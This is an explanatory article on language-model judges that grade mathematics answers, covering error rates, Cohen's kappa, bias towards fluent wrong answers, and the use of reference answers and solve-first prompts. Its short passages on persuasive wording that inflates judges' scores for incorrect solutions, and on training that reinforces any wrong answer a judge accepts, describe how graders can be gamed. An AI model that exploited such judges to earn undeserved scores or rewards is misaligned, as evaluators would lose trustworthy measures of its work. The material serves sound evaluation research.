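# Reference answers and solve-first grading for language-model judges

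## How do model judges grade answers, and how do wrong answers mislead them?

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades another language model's answers. Its prompt contains a question, one or two answers to grade, called candidate answers, and grading instructions. Some prompts also contain a reference answer to compare the candidates against. The judge replies with a short analysis and a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

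Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called grading by language models "LLM-as-a-judge" and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 against human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. This result was attractive because human grading is slow and expensive. But most of the test questions were open-ended and had no single right answer. A mathematics problem usually has one, so a judge that prefers a wrong answer has made a mistake.

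A language model can be a useful grader even where an answer key exists, because a program comparing strings can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were correct and had usually been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. A language model handles unfamiliar notation better, and it can also grade without a key.

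Judges' verdicts have two main uses. In benchmarks, the fraction of answers that the judge marks correct becomes the published score of the model under test. In training, the verdict becomes a reward. A model writes several answers to a problem, the judge grades them, and the training procedure makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes judges built for training, known as generative reward models, which write an analysis before the verdict. Grading errors make benchmark scores inaccurate, and in training they change the model itself, because the procedure reinforces any answer the judge accepts, even a wrong one.

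### Single and pairwise grading

In single grading, the judge gets one candidate answer and marks it correct or incorrect, or scores it on a scale. In pairwise grading, it gets two and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that pairwise grading is hard to scale, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but that single grading can miss small differences between two answers.

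In pairwise grading, the order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The common precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins twice. A weakness that matters more for mathematics is that both answers may be wrong, and a judge can easily mistake the better one for a correct one.

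### Measuring a judge's errors

A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge marks correct, and a false negative is a correct answer that it marks wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers marked correct, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers marked wrong. Some authors instead report the complements of these rates. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of correct answers marked correct, and specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of wrong answers marked wrong.

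To find these rates, somebody has to grade a sample by hand. Take an invented case in which a human and a judge both grade 100 answers:

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| **Judge: wrong** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 76 + 8 = 84 of the 100 answers, or 84%. The judge fails only 4 of the 80 right answers, a false negative rate of 5%, but it passes 12 of the 20 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 60%. Agreement is still high mostly because most of the answers were right.

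Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It asks how much agreement two graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall rate of "correct" verdicts but handed them out without looking. Here both would say "correct" with probability 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704, and both would say "wrong" with probability 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024, so the expected agreement is 0.728. Then

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) ≈ 0.41.

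A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means worse than chance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a rater who accepts every answer without reading it. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, this rater is 90% accurate but has a kappa of 0.

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists kappa among the usual measures of agreement between judges and people, though plain percentages remain common and can differ greatly from kappa. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges from nine providers, raw agreement overstated the judges' ability to tell answers apart by tens of percentage points. Kappa is also limited because it measures agreement with a particular human, who may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.50 between three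 model raters and a group of undergraduates reading worked solutions to competition problems, but the students were right only 81% of the time.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, one language-model judge covered by Gupta and Joshi accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If that judge supplied training rewards of 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", a correct answer would receive 0.838 on average and a wrong one 0.336. The training procedure learns from the difference between these averages, which is about half of what a perfect grader would provide. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model graders lean towards accepting answers, but one specialized mathematics reward model was an exception, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejecting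 39.2% of correct ones.

Judge errors also distort benchmark scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time would have an expected score of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would have an expected score of 84%, so the true gap of 40 points would shrink to 24.

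A model judge's accuracy depends a lot on what it has to assess. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) tested its benchmark's judges against a small sample of 80 human-labeled examples. A general-purpose judge that assessed the whole solution at once agreed poorly with the human labels, while a judge that looked only at the final answer agreed almost perfectly.

### Two causes of error

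A judge that cannot solve a problem can pass a wrong answer, because it has no result of its own to compare with the candidate's and must rely on whether the steps look plausible. It can also produce a false negative by working out a wrong result and rejecting a correct answer that differs from it. Such errors become more common as problems get harder. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the judge Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right verdict on 90% of grade-school word problems and 61% of competition problems. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges and found that better solvers were generally better judges.

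The other cause is that the answer being graded can mislead a judge, even one able to solve the problem itself. A 2023 example from Zheng and colleagues needs only primary-school arithmetic. Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The total is $100 + $90 + $90 = $280. GPT-4 had to choose the better of two wrong answers, $115 and $295.

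GPT-4 declared the second answer correct. In its written analysis, it correctly computed the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but then wrote that they add up to $295. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same question with no candidate answers in the prompt, it answered $280. GPT-4 could solve the problem, but a number already in the prompt had swayed its final addition.

The example was not isolated. In the same study, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 is an old model, but Sun and colleagues estimate that later judges solve correctly but judge wrongly roughly 15 to 35% of problems.

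The two causes call for different help. A judge that cannot solve the problem needs outside information, which an instruction to "check carefully" won't provide. A judge in GPT-4's position already has the information but needs some way to keep using it while reading the answer. In practice the two causes will often overlap, since a judge that solves a problem correctly six times in ten is presumably easier to sway than one that always gets it right. Having the judge solve the problem alone several times gives at least a rough idea of which cause is at work.

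### Wrong answers from stronger models

If the text of an answer can sway a judge, it matters who wrote it. Stephan and colleagues studied this in 2024 with open models and three sets of mathematics problems. Each judge read two worked solutions and had to say whether both, neither, or only one was correct, and if only one, which. The judges were very good at recognizing when both solutions were correct (over 95% for the best four) and had the most trouble when both were wrong.

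When exactly one of the two answers was correct, the judges' accuracy depended on which model had written it. If it came from the model that was stronger on that set of problems, judges usually identified it, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was sometimes close to 100%. If it came from the weaker model, judges tended to choose the stronger model's wrong answer, and their accuracy was often below 20%, worse than picking at random among the four possible verdicts.

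This suggests that judges rely on how an answer reads. A judge in this set-up sees only the two written solutions. If its verdicts depended on whether the steps were valid, a correct solution should do about equally well whichever model wrote it. Stronger models presumably write in a more orderly and confident way even when they are wrong, and a judge that takes such writing as a sign of correctness would produce this pattern. Stephan and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. To support it, they trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word choice or sequences of parts of speech, without following the mathematics, and these predicted roughly 70 to 75% of the verdicts correctly.

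A prediction rate of 75% is impressive only if it is well above the frequency of the most common verdict, which is the same problem kappa is meant to solve. Problems that a weak model solves and a strong one misses are also unusual. A judge that is itself a strong model may independently make the strong candidate's mistake on them, in which case style has little to do with its verdict. For ranking models, the bias does no harm, or even helps, because the large judges consistently picked the better model of a pair even though they did poorly on the individual problems that model got wrong.

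In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence. Persuasive wording raised the scores that all 14 judges they tested gave to incorrect mathematical solutions.

Zhou and colleagues dealt with part of the selection problem. They measured how often judges reject wrong answers in single grading, using only problems that each of their 15 models had answered wrongly at least once, so that strong and weak models faced the same questions. Judges still rejected fewer of the stronger models' wrong answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attributed the difference to the kind of mistake. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, whereas a strong model makes an early error, such as missing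 a case, and then reasons from it consistently. On this account, strong models' errors are harder to find, so a judge could miss them without being swayed by polish.

Both things probably happen. Zhu and colleagues followed a single model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training, which avoids comparing different model families. They took wrong answers to grade-school problems that raters had accepted when shown only the final answer, then let the raters read the reasoning too. The raters caught 72% of the wrong answers from before the training stage that tunes the model towards preferred responses, and 60% of those from after it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to greater fluency, which removes cues that would reveal an error. Their raters were small models such as GPT-4.1-mini, so the drop might be smaller with a stronger judge.

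A judge's false positive rate rises with the quality of the model being tested, which can distort benchmark comparisons. At the rates Zhou and colleagues measured, the judge would accept 32 of every 100 wrong answers from the weaker model and 83 of every 100 from the stronger one. The effect on published scores also depends on how many wrong answers each model gives, and a stronger model gives fewer. But if both models were right half the time and the judge accepted every correct answer, one would score 66% and the other about 92%, despite being equally accurate. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates, known as shared calibration, would not fix this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that evaluators have to justify shared calibration, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

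## How do judges use a reference answer or their own solution?

A language-model judge can grade answers in four ways. In plain grading, it has nothing to compare the candidate answers with. In the other three, evaluators have it compare them with a solution, to help it resist persuasive wrong answers. The solution may come from outside, or the judge may write its own before or after seeing the candidate answers.

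A problem from the appendix of Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper is short enough to follow through all of them. The task is to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds when x is less than 10 away from −5, so x is strictly between −15 and 5. The integers in that range are −14 to 4, which include 14 negative numbers, zero, and four positive numbers, for a total of 19.

The judge compares two candidate answers. Answer A states that there are 19 integers and gives no reasoning. Answer B splits the inequality into two cases, correctly derives −15 < x < 5, and starts listing the integers from −14 to 4, but then miscounts them as 20. This mistake is easy to make because 20 is the distance from −15 to 5.

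| Procedure | What the prompt contains, in order | What the judge writes, in order |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | Instructions, question, candidate answers | Comparison of the candidates, verdict |
| In-prompt solving | Instructions, question, candidate answers | Its own solution, comparison with that solution, verdict |
| Separate solving | First call: question only. Second call: instructions, question, solution from the first call, candidate answers | First call: solution. Second call: comparison with that solution, verdict |
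| Verified reference | Instructions, question, human-checked answer, candidate answers | Comparison with the reference, verdict |

### No reference

Under Zheng and colleagues' default prompt for pairwise grading, the judge weighs helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It starts by comparing the two responses and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie. The prompt doesn't require it to work out the answer. In the inequality problem, the judge would find B's mistake only if it counted the integers without being told to. Otherwise, B looks better on depth and detail and no worse on accuracy.

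An evaluator can ask the judge to grade only correctness. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that supply training rewards, includes such a prompt for single grading. The judge reads a mathematics problem and one solution, analyses them, and then answers yes or no. With this prompt, B gets no credit for detail, but the judge still sees no count other than B's 20.

### In-prompt solving

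Zheng and colleagues kept the materials in the same order but changed the instructions, telling the judge to solve the question "independently", step by step, before comparing both answers with its own. They called this a chain-of-thought judge, after the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

The weakness is that a language model produces each word from all the text before it, so the candidate answers, which come before its solution, can influence that solution even when the model is told to work independently. On the inequality, GPT-4 reproduced B's derivation almost word for word, with the same two cases, the same partial list of integers and the same total of 20. It then found that its result matched B's and declared 20 correct. It had accepted a wrong answer and rejected a right one, but its output looked like an independent check.

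### Separate solving

In separate solving, the model first receives the question without the candidates. In this step, GPT-4 divided the number line at −5, counted 10 integers from −5 to 4 and 9 from −14 to −6, and got 19. The evaluator then pastes this solution into a second prompt as the reference answer, between the question and the candidates, and instructs the judge to begin by comparing both candidates with it. This comparison is much easier than solving the problem while reading a candidate's mistake. If the judge follows the instruction, it picks A, because A's answer is 19 and B's is 20.

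The extra call adds little compute when there are many answers to grade, because the judge can reuse one solution for every answer to the same question. Six models make 15 pairs, and the judge sees each pair in both orders, so it would solve each question 30 times if it did so in the grading prompt, but only once in a separate call. However, a mistake in that one solution affects all 30 comparisons, whereas 30 fresh attempts would probably not all go wrong in the same way.

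### Verified reference

The judging prompt for a verified reference can be identical to the second prompt in separate solving. The only difference is that a competent person has written or checked the reference, so the judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. If the prompt gives 19 as the reference, even a judge that would have counted 20 by itself can identify A as the answer that matches. Later studies have found that verified references help most on problems the judge cannot solve.

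Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, used the single-grading version on three sets of general questions. The judge received the question, one candidate answer and the dataset's reference answer, and returned "true" or "false" with a short explanation. If the reference is 19, such a judge should return "false" for answer B.

A reference answer that a person has checked and the judge's own earlier attempt usually appear under the same label, so the judge cannot distinguish them. Only the evaluator knows which was used, and readers of a published result have to look up where the references came from.

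### The MT-Bench experiment

Zheng and colleagues compared three of these prompts on ten mathematics questions from MT-bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. The candidate answers came from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, two small open models. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, giving 20 trials per prompt, and a trial counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. The default prompt produced the 14 failures mentioned earlier (70%). In-prompt solving reduced this to 6 (30%), and a reference answer reduced it to 3 (15%).

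The references in that last result came from GPT-4, which answered each question in a separate call. Zheng and colleagues then included its answers in the judging prompt. No human wrote or checked these references for the experiment, so the drop from 14 failures to 3 is evidence for separate solving and doesn't show the effect of human references. Some of the references GPT-4 wrote for MT-bench later turned out to be wrong, which may account for some of the three remaining failures.

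Zheng and colleagues attribute the weaker result of in-prompt solving to copying. They write that in many cases the judge's own solution contained exactly the same mistake as the answers it was given, and they print the inequality as their example. The example is convincing because GPT-4 got the right count when it saw the question alone. But one example can't establish how many of the six failures came from copying, since GPT-4 may have been unable to solve some of the ten questions.

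The prompts also differ in their grading instructions. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 weighed six qualities, while under the other two it considered only correctness and helpfulness and was told to identify and correct mistakes. Some of the improvement from 14 failures to 6 may come from these narrower criteria. The comparison between 6 and 3 failures avoids this problem because those two prompts use the same criteria.

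Another limitation is that the experiment counted only false positives, where the judge accepts a wrong answer, so it provides almost no evidence about false negatives. A judge that called every answer wrong would have had no failures. The two candidate models were also weak at mathematics, winning only 7.5% and 18.0% of their mathematics comparisons in the paper's own ranking, so there were probably few correct answers for the judge to reject by mistake.

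The sample is also very small. The 20 trials are ten questions, each judged in both answer orders. The second order adds little information, because in a separate test of position effects, 86% of verdicts on mathematics questions stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Counting each question once turns 14 against 6 into roughly 7 of 10 against 3 of 10. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). The evidence for a gap between in-prompt and separate solving is weaker still, because a difference like 6 against 3 would arise by chance about 45% of the time even if all 20 trials were independent.

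The drop from 14 failures to 3 is harder to put down to luck, and it fits the copying seen in the inequality example. But the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size, for a GPT-4 version from early 2023. It is at best suggestive evidence that judges grade better when they solve the problem separately than when they solve it within the grading prompt.

### What the reference contains

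An evaluator who uses a reference must choose between a bare final answer and a worked solution. A bare answer, such as "19" for the inequality, is quick to write and check, and it leaves the judge little to misread. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on more efficient graders, pairs references with an instruction to compare only final answers and ignore the candidate's reasoning.

The drawback is that a candidate can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Suppose a third answer puts both ends of the range one place too low and counts the integers from −15 to 3. It also gets 19, so a judge that compares only final answers will accept it. That is fine if the benchmark scores only results, but a problem if the verdict is meant to reward sound reasoning. With a worked solution, the judge can see that the range should run from −14 to 4.

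A worked solution also has drawbacks. It takes longer to verify because a person has to check every line, and it gives the judge features other than the mathematics to match. A valid answer that solves the inequality by drawing a number line will look different from a reference that splits it into cases. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4's full answers as references. *P3* (2025), a paper on automatic prompt writing, takes a middle course in which the judge first compares the final answer with the reference, then checks the candidate's reasoning steps, and gives a score from 1 to 10.

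### Where the reference stands in the prompt

Zheng and colleagues and *BERT-as-a-Judge* place the reference after the question and before the candidate answers, while the *P3* prompt places it last. The order may matter even though the judge writes its verdict after reading everything, because most language models process text from left to right. The model can take the reference into account while processing a candidate answer only if the reference comes first.

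This is a reason to put the reference first, but not a strong one, because a judge that writes an analysis before its verdict can look back at both texts. The order of two candidates can change a verdict, so it is worth testing whether the position of the reference can too.

### Whether the judge must follow the reference

The instructions must also specify how much authority the reference has. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in question answering, where the judge decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference, even if the judge itself believes otherwise. The *BERT-as-a-Judge* prompt makes this explicit by forbidding the judge to use external knowledge. Under such instructions, a judge given a mistaken reference of 20 should accept answer B.

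Alternatively, the judge can consult the reference while forming its own view. A prompt in *Do Before You Judge* (2025) supplies a reference answer but also has the judge solve the problem step by step, then compare its result with both the reference and the candidate's answer. The judge can then notice a faulty reference, but the prompt has no rule for what to do when the reference and the judge's result disagree. If the judge copies B's count and gets 20 while the reference is 19, it has to choose between the reference and its own result, which matches B's.

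Whether a judge should defer to the reference or only consult it depends mainly on how reliable the reference is compared with the judge. Suppose the references are right on 98 of 100 problems and the judge alone is right on 80. Then the reference is right and the judge wrong on at least 18 problems, and the reverse is true on at most 2. A judge that trusted itself whenever the two differed would introduce far more errors than it corrected. Consulting helps only if the judge can recognize the rare cases in which the reference is wrong. The case for consulting a self-generated reference is weak for a different reason. The second opinion comes from the same model, this time after seeing the candidate answers.

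*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that earlier prompts included a reference but gave the judge little guidance on using it, and that they improved only modestly on grading without one. It proposes two more explicit prompts for pairwise grading. The first has the judge pick the output closer to the reference in quality and content, provided it still addresses the original instruction. The second, called RefMatch, has the judge focus mainly on matching meaning and style and pick the output that more closely resembles the reference.

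That paper deals with tasks that have no single right answer, where resemblance to a good example is a reasonable standard. The same standard would be risky for mathematics. A worked reference for the inequality looks much more like answer B, which has two cases and a list of integers, than like A's single sentence. A judge that matched style could prefer B even if its prompt included the correct count of 19.

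### A grading pipeline from 2026

When a trusted answer exists, evaluators often don't start with a model judge. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, a paper on a method for training models that use tools, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) grade with a program first in nearly every case and use a model judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, as the fallback.

For mathematics, the program compares the candidate's final answer symbolically with the reference, so different ways of writing the same quantity can match. On the inequality, it would accept 19 and reject 20 without calling the judge. The program calls the judge only when the reference is a description in words that no matching program can handle. The judge then receives the question, the reference, the candidate's response (cut off at 8,000 characters) and the extracted final answer. It may accept mathematically equivalent forms, and it replies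 "correct" or "incorrect".

For questions that require searching for information, the program looks for an exact match with a list of accepted answers. If it finds one, it marks the response correct. If it doesn't, but the response contains an answer, the judge grades the response. The judge can then accept correct answers with unexpected wording, such as "USA" for "United States". Because the judge can overturn the program's rejections but not its acceptances, any mistakes it adds are false positives. In mathematics, the judge doesn't review failed matches, so a correct answer that the program can't parse is marked wrong. This probably has little effect on benchmarks whose answers are integers or short expressions.

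Zhang and colleagues make an exception for BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches with long free-form answers, and use the judge as the main grader. Its instructions are an extreme case of following the reference, because it may not try to solve the problem or argue for any other answer, and it considers only whether the response matches the reference answer.

Other recent work also has a program check answers first and sends only the unsettled ones to a judge. Zhu and colleagues compared strings on two mathematics benchmarks and passed unmatched answers to GPT-5.2, which extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference. In *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark on scientific diagrams, the program attaches a confidence score to its verdict, and the judge sees the answer only if that score is below 0.85. Humans checked 200 verdicts and agreed with 99.2% of the program's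 and 94.3% of the judge's. The judge's lower figure is to be expected because it gets the ambiguous cases.

A judge that grades only the answers rules fail to accept can still decide most of a model's score. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can acquire olympiad-level skills from textbooks, reports on 6,720 answers from the small model Qwen3-8B. The rules accepted 739 of them. The other 5,981 went to a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which accepted 1,753, many of them rearranged equations or the same quantity under another name. The judge therefore supplied 70% of the accepted answers and raised the model's score from 11% to 37%. *StudyBench* calculates that the rules find only 29.65% of correct answers, but this assumes that the judge's verdicts were all correct. If the judge was too lenient, the rules missed fewer correct answers than this figure suggests.

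Papers differ on whether such a judge should also supply training rewards. *StudyBench* uses only the rules for training and keeps the judge for the leaderboard. This avoids rewarding wrong answers that the judge accepts, but *StudyBench* estimates that the rules also withhold the reward from about 70% of correct answers. *SearchArt* (2026), a method for training search agents, uses both rules and a judge. An answer that passes the rules earns the full reward. When the rules are inconclusive, the judge compares the answer with the reference and assigns a reward between 0 and 1. *SearchArt* acknowledges that rewards from a model judge are less stable, but accepts this to recognize paraphrases, alternative names and answers in other languages.

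## How much does a correct reference answer improve grading?

A correct reference improves almost every judge that researchers have tested, but by widely varying amounts. It adds three to five percentage points of accuracy on competition mathematics that the judge can nearly always solve, and it can add more than thirty on graduate-level science questions. In a proper test, the same judge grades the same answers twice, once without a reference and once with a reference that somebody has checked. The MT-bench experiment instead used GPT-4's own unchecked references.

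### References written by experts

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test on business and finance questions. They revised their results in April 2026. A team of financial analysts wrote 160 questions, arranged as 80 two-turn conversations, with a worked reference answer for each question. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check.

In one example, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and the question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years and charges nine months, or $7,875, to 2023. Abigail has paid only $3,000 by the end of 2023, so the answer records the other $4,875 as owed. A judge that doesn't apply this accounting rule could easily pass an answer that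 charges just the $3,000.

Krumdick and colleagues added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-bench. They found that 15 of GPT-4's reference answers to these questions were wrong or reached the right result through invalid reasoning, so they corrected the set by hand.

Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and any mistake made the whole response incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict. The rest provided 1,036 cases for single grading and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, for pairwise grading.

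Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge voted five times on every case, and the majority vote became its verdict. In pairwise grading, the judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and inconsistent choices counted as ties. Since the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human graders, first without a reference and then with the human reference.

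| Judge | Pairwise, judge's own answer correct | Pairwise, judge's own answer wrong | Single, judge's own answer correct | Single, judge's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 → 0.92 | 0.30 → 0.83 | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.39 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.67 → 0.91 | −0.08 → 0.75 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
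| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 → 0.77 | 0.13 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

The reference helped in all 20 comparisons. In pairwise grading, it raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.14 on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and by 0.53 on questions it had got wrong. All five judges gained more on the questions they had got wrong, except that Yi 1.5 34B gained about equally on both kinds in pairwise grading. It had judged poorly even on questions it could answer, so it had plenty of room to improve there too.

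Oddly, GPT-4o with a reference has a higher kappa in single grading on the questions it had answered incorrectly (0.81) than on those it had answered correctly (0.59). This is probably because kappa tends to fall when nearly all the answers belong to one class, and most models presumably also answer correctly the questions that GPT-4o gets right. Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. With a reference, GPT-4o's F1 was nearly the same on both kinds of question (0.86 and 0.84). Without one, it was 0.83 on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and 0.34 on the rest.

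The split between solvable and unsolvable questions is rough because it rests on one answer per question. If a judge solves a question half the time, chance decides which column that question falls in. The real difference between the two groups may therefore be larger than the table shows.

A more serious problem is that the human graders worked from the same references as the judges. Their instructions were to grade as if the reference were correct and to reject an answer whose intermediate steps disagreed with it. A judge with the reference therefore shared the graders' standard, which a judge without it had to guess. This matters little when an answer has the wrong final figure, but more when it takes a valid route that the reference doesn't follow. Some of the gain in kappa may come from such cases.

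### Does it matter who wrote the reference?

To test whether a longer prompt would make the judges more careful whatever it contained, Krumdick and colleagues gave them references borrowed from other questions. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a borrowed one, and 0.69 with the proper human reference. The large gap between the borrowed and proper references shows that the judges were using the reference's content.

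On the same questions, the judges reached 0.61 with references that GPT-4o had written and humans had marked correct. The margins of error (0.06 and 0.07) are large enough that the human-written references may have had no real advantage. This matters because an expert can usually check a solution faster than write one. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that checked model-written references are sufficient, but they advise against using unchecked ones.

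A reference can also make up for a judge's smaller size. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with a human reference could grade better than GPT-4o without one. In single grading, Qwen's kappas with the reference were 0.54 and 0.56, while GPT-4o's without it were 0.46 and 0.16. The two judges' figures cover somewhat different questions, because each judge got different ones right, but both of Qwen's are higher than either of GPT-4o's.

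References also reduced the judges' tendency to favour their own answers. On average, judges accepted more of their own wrong answers than of other models', and a human reference narrowed this difference. Badshah and Sajjad similarly found no significant self-favouring in 2024 when the prompt included reference answers, and models could accurately grade answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly.

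### Larger tests with answer keys

The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024 and early 2025. *VerifyBench* includes several newer open models as judges and covers general reasoning, logic and mathematics, with questions from 41 public sources. Twenty-two models produced 176,000 answers to 8,000 questions, and Llama 3.3 70B provisionally labelled them correct or incorrect. At least two people then checked four answers to each question, and a third settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, with equal numbers of numerical, algebraic, multiple-choice and short-text answers. Each question comes with one correct and one wrong answer, which the judge grades separately, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

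| Judge | Accuracy without reference (%) | Accuracy with reference (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.50 | 44.15 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.35 | 60.95 | 5.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.10 | 73.05 | 8.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.00 | 83.25 | 8.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.10 | 81.10 | 19.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.40 | 92.00 | 17.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.75 | 94.00 | 18.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.90 | 95.80 | 16.90 |
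| Qwen3-235B | 80.15 | 93.80 | 13.65 |

Because half the answers are correct, chance agreement is always 50%, and kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. Qwen3-32B's improvement from 78.90% to 95.80% therefore raises kappa from about 0.58 to 0.92, similar in size to the gains Krumdick and colleagues measured. Here too, a small judge with a reference beats a large one without it. Qwen3-4B scores 92.00% with the reference, while Qwen3-235B, which is nearly sixty times larger, scores 80.15% without it.

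The smallest Llama models gained little or nothing from a reference answer. A judge with a reference still has to read a long answer, find the result and decide whether it is equivalent to the reference. Llama 3.2 1B seems unable to do this, as it scores below chance with or without the reference. Judges that could compare answers well but had trouble solving the problems gained the most.

*VerifyBench* also tested reward models that pick the better of two answers without seeing a reference. The best reached 78%, so being trained to evaluate answers evidently didn't make up for not having the reference.

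How well a judge compares answers with the reference also matters when its verdicts serve as training rewards. In an experiment in *VerifyBench*, several judges, all given references, supplied the rewards for training a small model on mathematics. Judges that had scored well on the benchmark, such as Qwen3-4B, clearly improved the model, while weaker ones sometimes made it worse.

The standard set is fairly easy for a good judge with a reference. VerifyBench-Hard is a harder set of 1,000 answers, sampled from those on which five strong judges, given the reference, split three to two. Humans then decided the correct labels. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, a model specially trained to check answers, tied for the best accuracy at 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, down from 93.15% on the standard set. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 70.9%, because 709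 of the 1,000 are wrong.

Low scores on this set are unavoidable for the five judges that did the sorting, since at least two of them misjudged each answer in it. GPT-4o wasn't one of the five, so its drop of 20 points is better evidence that some comparisons remain hard even with the correct answer in the prompt. VerifyBench-Hard has no matching results without references, so it measures the errors that remain but can't show how many the reference removed.

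Sun and colleagues gave twelve judges the correct answer in pairwise grading. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects). Averaged over the three sets, the six judges with 32 billion parameters had accuracies of 66.7–81.6% without the answer and 92.6–96.5% with it. The six judges with 7 billion parameters rose from 60.0–69.5% to 82.6–91.5%. Sun and colleagues describe the result as convergence at about 95%, which fits only the larger judges.

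The convergence suggests that the larger judges differed mostly in how well they could find the answer. But the labels in this test come from the same key that the judges received. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that part of a reference's advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. A score of 95% therefore shows that the judge could match answers to a key, but not that it could find flaws in the reasoning.

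### Why is the gain largest where the judge can't solve the problem?

Without a reference, the judge has to supply its own standard of comparison. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of this, in which the judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability *c*, and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches. There are *k* possible answers, and when the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the *k* − 1 wrong ones.

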